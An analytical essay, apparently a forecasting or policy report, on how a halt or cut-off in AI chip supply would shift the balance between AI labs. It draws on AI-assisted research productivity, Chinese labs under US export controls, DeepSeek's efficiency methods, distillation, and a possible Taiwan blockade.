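OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the individual research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026).

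By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day its researchers worked, up from less than one before June. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown a lot. People still chose the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

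Doing tasks faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, a July note by METR (2026) calculated, using a standard economic formula, that their total output would be 2.8 times as high (the square root of eight). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain very unlikely as of April 2026. With fixed chips, Greenblatt's formula implies that 2.8 times the labor would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling the pace would require 3.5 times the labor.

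### How better internal models could widen a lead

A lab with better models can use them for research that produces still better models, so its lead could widen during a halt even though nobody gets more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. In that case, a lead of a few months would matter a great deal.

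Under Greenblatt's formula, A's lead could grow even without compounding. Suppose A has 1.5 times as much research compute as B and equally many researchers, and A's models make those researchers three times as productive while B's make them twice as productive. A then has 1.5 times B's labor and compute, so its software progresses 1.5 times as fast. If B's software efficiency grows 2.5-fold in a year, A's grows almost 4-fold. Counting chips and software together, A's lead grows from a factor of 1.5 to about 2.4.

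Lab A can keep this advantage only if Lab B can't copy its methods. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it tries hard to prevent copying. A lab can also use a new model internally for months before it sells access, so its researchers may have better tools than anyone outside.

So far, AI-assisted research hasn't put one lab far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic scored nearly the same on Epoch's index in September 2026, and Google returned to the top three on another index that month. But labs were still getting new chips then, so a lab with less effective research tools could compensate by using more compute.

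### Experiments, agents' own chips and bought access

Even a lab with much better research agents would need chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor on fixed chips makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if labor and compute can't easily replace each other, and research on whether they can is conflicting. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A halt in chip supply would therefore limit a leader with excellent agents more than a leader short of good ideas.

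Agents also need chips to run, but so far this is probably a minor limit. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. If OpenAI earns as much per dollar of serving compute as Anthropic does, $23,000 of AI costs about $3,400 to run. That would rent about 50 H100s for a day at October's average price of $2.74 an hour. If 2,000 researchers all used that much, they would need about 100,000 H100s, or 12% of OpenAI's estimated research compute at the end of 2025, but at the median rate they would need only about a tenth as many.

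The true cost would be higher in a halt, because a lab short of serving compute could have sold the same AI to customers at list prices. Median usage also roughly quadrupled in about two months, from just over $600 a day in mid-August. If that growth continued for another year, agents would compete seriously with experiments for a fixed number of chips.

A lagging lab can narrow the difference by buying access to its rival's models. Forlini notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are already customers of Anthropic. If a lab had 1,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI a day, 250 days a year, it would pay $600 million a year, which is little compared with what leading labs spend on chips. If B in the example bought access to models as good as those A's researchers use, both labs would have the same labor. A's software would then progress 1.2 times as fast as B's instead of 1.5 times, with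 the remaining difference due to A's extra chips.

But B could buy only what A chose to sell. A could keep its best model to itself, forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones, or limit sales when it ran short of compute to serve customers. If A moved chips from customers to research during a halt, it would have less access to sell when B needed it most. B could turn to another leading lab, and would be much worse off only if all of them cut back. It could also use open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw once B has downloaded them, though they are a few months behind the best closed models.

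## Chinese labs under US export controls

Since October 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, while American labs have bought as many as they could get. This is the closest case to an experiment on a supply cut, because only one group of labs lost access to the best chips. After four years, Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, but their best models are only months behind.

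### How the controls tightened

| Date | US decision | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | H20, a much slower chip with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Memory they had bought in advance |
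| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Huawei's chips, and the prospect of H20s again from July |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | H200s in principle, but sales stalled |
| November 2026 | License requirement for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Smaller amounts of overseas compute |

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 chips to fall just below the US export limits. The H800 had the same processor as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that these modified chips made the rise of the Chinese lab DeepSeek possible.

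Chinese companies also had time to prepare, which labs would not have before an earthquake. News of the memory limits leaked in July 2024, five months before they took effect, and according to RAND, Chinese firms bought enough memory for the next few years.

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, got processors from TSMC through another Chinese company that hid that Huawei was the customer. RAND estimates that it got about 3 million, enough to make chips equivalent to a million H100s. Blablová and Rahman (2025) put the number at more than 2 million in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. TSMC says it complied with the export controls.

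Smugglers also brought in complete chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. But Epoch doubts that smuggling has supplied the millions of chips China would need to come near the American hyperscalers.

Chinese companies that were allowed to buy Nvidia's chips still couldn't be sure of getting them. When uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed confirmed orders. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty", according to CNAS. Like the carmakers in 2020, Chinese buyers lost their place in the queue partly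 because suppliers couldn't rely on their orders.

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could also rent American chips abroad, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, anyone supplying US chips to a data center outside the United States needs a license if the site provides Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

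### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. That was about a million H100-equivalents, shared by dozens of AI developers and many other users. OpenAI alone used 1.74 million. Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, so the most successful Chinese labs may have had more compute than it suggests.

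China's compute can grow even as its share of the world's total falls. The world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year, so a country whose compute only doubled would lose almost 40% of its share in a year. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024. But most were weakened versions such as the H20, and a million H20s have only as much 8-bit compute as about 150,000 H100s. Chinese labs thus kept getting chips, but faced a severe shortage of good ones.

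Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If it met that target and all 400,000 were the stronger 910C, they would equal about 300,000 H100s by their specifications, roughly the amount Anthropic rented from SpaceX in a single data center in May 2026. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new compute in China in 2025, mainly because Nvidia's official exports paused.

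Huawei now depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which can't buy the best lithography machines. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips reportedly work, compared with 90% at TSMC. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of stricter controls, projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's own chip development hasn't yet closed this gap in volume, but experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say tighter restrictions give Beijing more reason to speed it up.

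The total also overstates how much training Chinese labs can do. Developers describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, so many labs use Huawei's chips to serve customers and save their Nvidia chips for training.

### How far behind the models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measures the gap in models by treating them like students taking the same exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the formula

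probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI then looks up when American models first matched the current ability of the best Chinese model. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro would succeed half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

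Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its capabilities index. It finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Other organizations report the gap as a percentage difference in scores.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
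| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Epoch AI's four-month figure is for the gap between open-weight and closed models, but it is a useful check because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

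The narrowing looks more dramatic in percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) reports the index's figure as 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the Bloomberg figures. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, gives the most recent figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

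As the example of labs A and B showed, percentage gaps shrink as scores approach the maximum, sometimes even while the follower falls further behind in relative terms. If the leader's score rises from 90 to 97 and the follower's from 85 to 94.5, the gap falls from 5.6% to 2.6%, but the follower goes from making 1.5 times as many errors as the leader to making 1.8 times as many. The estimates in months are better evidence, and they suggest that the gap in models has stayed roughly level since 2023, or narrowed a little, while China's share of compute has fallen.

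### Why the compute gap and the model gap moved differently

When all labs are improving quickly, a large gap in compute causes only a modest delay, and the delay can grow much more slowly than the compute gap. In the worked example, OpenAI's chips and software together improved about tenfold a year. At that pace, a Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute and equally good software would be twelve months behind. If the Chinese lab's compute then doubled in a year while OpenAI's quadrupled, it would have a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, but the delay would grow only to about sixteen months.

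The figure of a tenth is an assumption, since Chinese labs rarely publish how much compute they have. But if it is roughly right, an average delay of seven months is shorter than compute alone would predict. Compute rented abroad may account for part of the difference. Chinese labs could also have shortened the delay by inventing more efficient methods, using methods that others published, and distilling American models.

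The effect of the controls is hard to judge because we don't know how good Chinese models would have been without them. Chinese labs already trailed before October 2022, and American labs have also had more money. A constant delay of seven months could mean that the controls did little, or that they stopped Chinese labs from catching up.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek became the best-known efficiency-focused lab after releasing V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek therefore started with more hardware than most young labs.

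DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes several ways to get more from each chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, but it divides most of them into small groups called experts and uses only 37 billion for each token. This takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed by a model of the same size that uses all its parameters, although such a model would probably perform better.

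A language model also has to store information about the earlier tokens in a conversation. DeepSeek compressed this information into much shorter lists of numbers, a method it calls multi-head latent attention. In V2, the model before V3, this and related changes cut the memory needed for this information by 93% compared with an older DeepSeek model. The saving matters most when DeepSeek is serving customers, because one chip can handle more conversations at once.

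DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. In direct response to export controls, it worked around the H800's slow links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage data traffic and arranging the work so that chips could calculate while they waited for data. Labs elsewhere had already used mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic, so scarcity gave DeepSeek a stronger reason to develop those ideas further but didn't produce them.

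### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek's report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, though many news reports treated it as the cost of building the model. The figure also leaves out staff and the cost of owning the chips. At around $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million.

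SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker H20s, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. If the chip estimate is right, V3's final training run used only 4% of the chips. This fits with OpenAI, where most research compute goes to experiments. DeepSeek later said turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again counting only the final training.

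Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly in line with normal progress in efficiency. He said it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower but not extraordinarily low cost. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but the comparison is reasonable. A lab that trails by eight months can use eight months of software improvements, so it should need less compute than the leader did for the same result.

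### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of those tests aren't public. The table compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
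| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 42% |

V4 Pro trails by 6 or 7 points on the two well-known tests but by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret. Developers may have tuned their models for the well-known tests, deliberately or not, but that can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro does even worse on the hacking challenges, which are public. Chinese models may also be weaker at long, multi-step tasks.

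V4 Pro is still good value. It was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This advantage is useful but much smaller than the story of the $5.6 million model suggests. DeepSeek also reportedly trained its latest model on American chips that the US bans from sale to China. If so, V4 Pro's results don't show what a lab can do with only the chips that the controls allow.

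### Moonshot and the use of published methods

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world shortly afterwards. In tests that CAISI ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks but well behind the leading American models.

Moonshot AI built K3 partly on published methods. *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 for each token. K3 also uses a version of DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 attention layers, so Moonshot could start from DeepSeek's results instead of repeating its experiments. Most of the other layers use a kind of attention that Moonshot developed itself and that needs less compute.

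American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, so publication helps a lagging lab only if the leaders didn't already have something as good. Published methods probably do more to keep Chinese labs close to each other. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, DeepSeek's V4 Pro overtook it in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 and K3 followed within three months. The chip shortage hasn't kept any one Chinese lab in the lead, and the largest chip buyers haven't had the top-rated models. Tencent and ByteDance each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, many times more than a startup like Moonshot could afford. However, CAISI mostly tests models it can download, so it may have missed Tencent's and ByteDance's best ones.

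The leaders of Chinese labs nevertheless describe compute as a serious limit. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said that American labs used enormous amounts of compute to research next-generation models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

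Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3, according to reporting by The Information that Cornelißen cites. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot now expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. If each new model is six months behind the frontier on release and falls another month behind every month until the next one, Moonshot would be nine months behind on average with releases every six months. With releases every twelve months, it would be twelve months behind on average, and eighteen just before each release.

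The new limit of 750 H100s is low for this kind of work. DeepSeek V3's final training run would have taken about five months on that many chips, and Chinese models have grown since. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Part of the computing capacity that Chinese labs lose may therefore go directly to their American rivals.

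### What distillation can do

A lab can distill a model that it can't download by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers contain solutions that the stronger model's developer may have used a great deal of compute to find. The lab still needs its own chips to train on the answers.

In a small-scale test reported in its R1 paper, DeepSeek found that training a small model on a stronger model's answers worked far better than training it by trial and error. It used two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the copy trained on R1's answers solved 73%. The second method requires a stronger model to learn from, however, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take more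 powerful base models and larger-scale training.

### How much distillation explains

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the US in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique.

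In the same Reuters report, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which would benefit from the policies it recommends, sides with the US government. It argues that Chinese labs have stayed close only through their talent, their access to American chips and distillation, and that closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

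The number of answers a lab copies from another lab's model doesn't determine how much they help, because even a modest number of good ones can matter late in training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into its smaller models.

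Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, in November 2026 but missed that date, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new limits on overseas compute could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distill Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Labs wouldn't go to this trouble if distillation contributed little. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in November by improving the design of an existing model, and it says the result matches models three or four times as large.

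Distillation might also explain why Chinese models are much better at some tasks than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's weak results on hacking tasks. A lab can copy only the answers a model gives, and American labs block many requests for help with hacking. Less training on long tasks, due to a shortage of compute, would produce a similar pattern.

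On this evidence, distillation saves Chinese labs several months of work on each model, but it doesn't replace their own research. The question should become easier to answer in 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* notes that American labs and the US government are now restricting access to both models and chips. If Chinese labs fall much further behind, though, it will be hard to tell which restriction contributed more.

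### Where scarcity hurts most

RAND argues that comparing the best models misses the main effect of the controls. A country with few chips can still concentrate enough of them on one important training run, but it can't support many leading labs, try many approaches at once or serve customers on a large scale. RAND compares AI systems to employees, and with roughly ten times as much compute as China, the US could put about ten times as many to work.

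Lin's complaint that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute supports this argument, as does the difference in revenue. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and by the end of that year Anthropic was earning as much in just over four days. Low prices, cheaper chips and weaker demand could explain part of the difference, but a lab that can't serve many customers also has less money for its next model.

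RAND's distinction between the best model and the wider industry is less convincing now that AI agents do a growing share of the research, because a lab short of compute for experiments and agents would eventually build worse models too. RAND itself expected the controls to have more effect as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to run as one system.

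RAND also predicted that China would match American models in 2025. China nearly did by Stanford's measure, but it was still months behind in 2026 by CAISI's.

### What would change if every lab lost its supply

Chinese labs caught up while American labs kept adding compute, training stronger models and selling access to them, so there was always a better model to distill. If nobody got new chips, a lagging lab could still distill the existing models, and the leaders would pull away more slowly than before. But once it had learned all it could from those models, it would have to wait for the leaders' next advance or make its own.

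Leading labs would probably also sell less access, to save chips for research. So far, American labs have tried to deny Chinese labs access mainly to protect their lead, but in a halt their American competitors could lose access too.

The overseas data centers that helped Moonshot train K3 had chips to rent out because the world's supply was growing. If that growth halted, a startup would have to outbid OpenAI and Google for them, and smugglers would have fewer new chips to divert. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes a related distinction between capabilities that China develops itself and those that depend on American chips and models. It argues that the current gap in months doesn't show how large the gap would be if American labs deliberately slowed down.

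A worldwide halt would also stop China's share of compute from falling, because American labs would no longer be adding chips. The share could rise if Huawei kept producing chips while TSMC could not.

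## A cut-off of chips from Taiwan

In Taiwan, TSMC makes and packages the processors for nearly every leading AI chip, so a blockade or war could stop most of the world's new compute at once. Chinese labs would lose less of their current supply than American labs would, because Huawei now gets its processors from SMIC on the mainland. But American companies would start with many times more installed chips.

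*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that bettors on the prediction market Manifold gave an invasion of Taiwan a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% might be slightly too high. Neither figure seems to include blockades.

### Two versions of a cut-off

In the milder version, China blockades Taiwan for six months and TSMC's factories survive. Finished chips couldn't leave the island, so deliveries would stop sooner than after a factory accident, when chips already in production would keep shipping for up to four months. The factories might soon have to stop too, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and TSMC needs imported memory to finish AI chips. A looser blockade that let cargo planes through would do much less harm, since chips are light and valuable enough to send by air.

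In the other version, a war destroys the factories and rebuilding takes years. China would gain little even if it captured them intact. Much of TSMC's advantage is its engineers' knowledge, and according to the LessWrong post, China probably couldn't win their cooperation. The foreign companies that maintain the machines would probably leave.

China could also disrupt production without open war. Domino Theory suggests that a cyberattack on TSMC's factories could slow American AI development with less severe political consequences than a military attack.

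Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 14 million of them in that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, companies sold about 35 million more, and the total is now about 55 million. At the same growth rate, they would sell another 34 million in the first half of 2027. TSMC's limited capacity may prevent such fast growth, but a six-month blockade could still hold back about half as much compute as the industry has ever sold.

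### What factories elsewhere could still make

| Manufacturer | What it could make | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 4-nanometer processors, including some for Nvidia | Its packaging plants there haven't opened |
| Samsung | Processors, HBM and packaging | Customers would have to adapt their designs |
| Intel | Processors and packaging | Customers would have to adapt their designs, and its packaging for TPUs isn't yet in mass production |
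| SMIC | Huawei's Ascend chips | Low yields and limited supplies of HBM |

Chips from TSMC's Arizona factory have to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, 2025). TSMC added packaging plants to its Arizona plans only in March 2025 (Fortune, *tsmc makes a 100 billion bet*, 2025). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

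Without those packaging plants, a factory could supply no finished Blackwell chips. Its output with packaging can be roughly calculated. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest processors that lithography machines can print. Each Blackwell chip uses two, so if 80% of the processors work, one wafer yields 24 chips. A factory that gave 1,000 wafers a month to Blackwell could therefore supply 290,000 chips a year, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents. At an illustrative 5,000 wafers a month, it could supply 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, almost a tenth of the world's estimated sales in 2026.

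Samsung and Intel couldn't quickly take over TSMC's orders. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, says that adapting a chip to another company's manufacturing process takes years. Some customers are looking for alternatives. Forkast reports that Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a custom 2-nanometer chip, though Anthropic has declined to confirm the talks. Such a project would help little if the cut-off came in 2027.

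China would at first make most of the AI chips still in production. Huawei's projected output for 2026 is 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of the 35 million H100-equivalents sold that year, Huawei would make about 800,000, or just over 2% of the world's total. Its projected output for 2027 is about a million.

Even these figures may be too high. Domino Theory puts Huawei's 2025 output at roughly 200,000 Ascend chips. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s, so Huawei would have needed a fivefold increase to reach the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in 2026.

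World output of AI compute might therefore fall to 2 or 3% of its 2026 level at first. It could rise to around 10% if Arizona supplied the 5,000 wafers in the example and another company packaged the chips. American buyers would get most of the added compute.

### How a six-month blockade would affect OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the forecasts in the worked example, OpenAI will start 2027 with about 5.5 gigawatts and Anthropic with about 5. The table assumes that OpenAI plans to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and Anthropic 9.5, and that a blockade prevents half of the two labs' combined planned additions.

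| What happens in 2027 | OpenAI (gigawatts) | Anthropic (gigawatts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blockade | 12 | 9.5 | 1.3 to 1 for OpenAI |
| Half the additions arrive, in proportion to plans | 8.75 | 7.25 | 1.2 to 1 for OpenAI |
| Half arrive, and OpenAI's order comes first | 11 | 5 | 2.2 to 1 for OpenAI |
| Half arrive, and Anthropic's order comes first | 6.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 to 1 for Anthropic |

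The blockade itself would hardly change the ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's, but the order of chip deliveries afterwards could leave OpenAI with more than twice Anthropic's compute or put Anthropic ahead. Neither lab buys much from TSMC directly, so the outcome would depend largely on how TSMC divided its production among Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon. If TSMC served Nvidia first, OpenAI would probably gain on Anthropic, which relies more on Google's and Amazon's chips.

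American sales law and government priority orders could affect how Nvidia or Broadcom divided its chips among customers, but they would have less force over TSMC in Taiwan. After a blockade, TSMC might favor customers that paid in advance, or those whose governments had helped Taiwan.

### Which American labs could withstand a longer cut-off

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that events such as military conflict, a blockade or economic coercion in the Taiwan Strait could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. The filing also mentions natural disasters in Taiwan and short supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea and the United States, according to the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS (翁 (2026), in *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*). Much of Anthropic's capacity depends on a few chip and memory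 suppliers, mostly in East Asia (Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*).

Anthropic says it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini). It earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* (Yu, 2026). With a fixed number of chips, the company could keep growing at anything like that pace only by raising prices steeply or serving customers much more efficiently.

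All American labs would lose their expected deliveries, but some could get more chips from their parent companies. The table uses figures for the end of 2025 because comparable ones for 2026 don't exist. It assumes that 80% of the chips Google and Meta owned were running.

| Lab | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | Compute if its parent gave it every running chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 4.0 |
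| OpenAI | 1.74 | No parent with chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | No parent with chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Already uses its own |

Google could give DeepMind more than twice as much compute as OpenAI used, but only by cutting off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and shutting down AI features in its own products. Giving DeepMind a tenth of the chips it wasn't already using would be enough for it to overtake OpenAI.

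OpenAI would be limited to the chips covered by its rental contracts. The companies that own those chips have less reason than Google to take them back, because Oracle and CoreWeave have no leading lab and Microsoft's models are well behind OpenAI's.

Anthropic is more exposed because SpaceX and Google, which rent chips to it, both have labs that could use them. If SpaceX ended its leases, SpaceXAI would gain most of what Anthropic lost, so a lagging lab could become a serious competitor in compute during a cut-off without receiving any new chips.

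Meta would be well placed in compute but not in models. It could move chips from recommendation systems to its lab without needing a supplier's permission, though it would lose some advertising revenue. Whether it could catch up in model quality would depend on its researchers and on how much it could learn from stronger models.

### How long China would need to match the American stock of chips

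The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is still about the same, they now own roughly 39 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies probably own about 2 million, since their share was just over 5% and falling. The table shows how long Chinese factories would need to make up the difference of 37 million if American companies received no new chips.

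| Chinese output after the cut-off | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 150,000 H100-equivalents a year, with no growth | About 250 |
| 1 million a year, with no growth | 37 |
| 1 million in the first year, then growing 25% a year | 10 |
| 1 million in the first year, then doubling every year | 5 |
| 1 million in the first year, then tripling every year | 4 |

The 25% growth rate is close to what the projections for Huawei imply between 2026 and 2027. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so total output could be higher. But they would compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and for memory, and SMIC would still lack the best lithography machines. Faster growth would therefore require a manufacturing breakthrough as well as more money.

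American chips would wear out during a ten-year cut-off, so China could catch up sooner. Chips made in Arizona would delay this. If Arizona delivered 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, China's output would have to grow well beyond 1 million a year before the gap began to shrink.

China could match a single American lab much sooner if it concentrated its chips. OpenAI's expected 5.5 gigawatts would equal about 5 million H100s at its 2025 ratio of compute to electrical power. The real number is probably higher because newer chips do more with the same power. If Beijing gave one lab all of China's existing chips, equal to 2 million H100s, and the equivalent of another million every year, that lab would reach 5 million in three years. Those chips would have to come from every other Chinese company that uses AI.

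### How the cut-off would change China's delay in models

Chinese labs could fall further behind in time even while they gained in compute. In the earlier calculation, a Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute was twelve months behind. If software alone improved, at 2.5-fold a year, the same tenfold gap would put the lab 30 months behind.

Suppose the Chinese lab's compute then grew in line with China's total, from 2 million to 5 million over three years, while OpenAI's stayed fixed. OpenAI's compute advantage would fall from 10:1 to 4:1, and the Chinese lab's delay would fall from 30 months to 18, which is still longer than before the war.

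Distillation could shorten the delay, and slower software progress would lengthen it. The result also depends on whether American labs can keep their data centers safe. In a war between the United States and China, both sides might attack data centers and chip factories, physically or by hacking.

The LessWrong post leaves open which country would gain. It argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage, because China also relies on chips from Taiwan and would lose the American chips it now buys or smuggles. If the war had little to do with AI, Chinese chip factories would probably survive, according to the post. If each side disabled the other's factories, America's larger stock of installed chips could be decisive.

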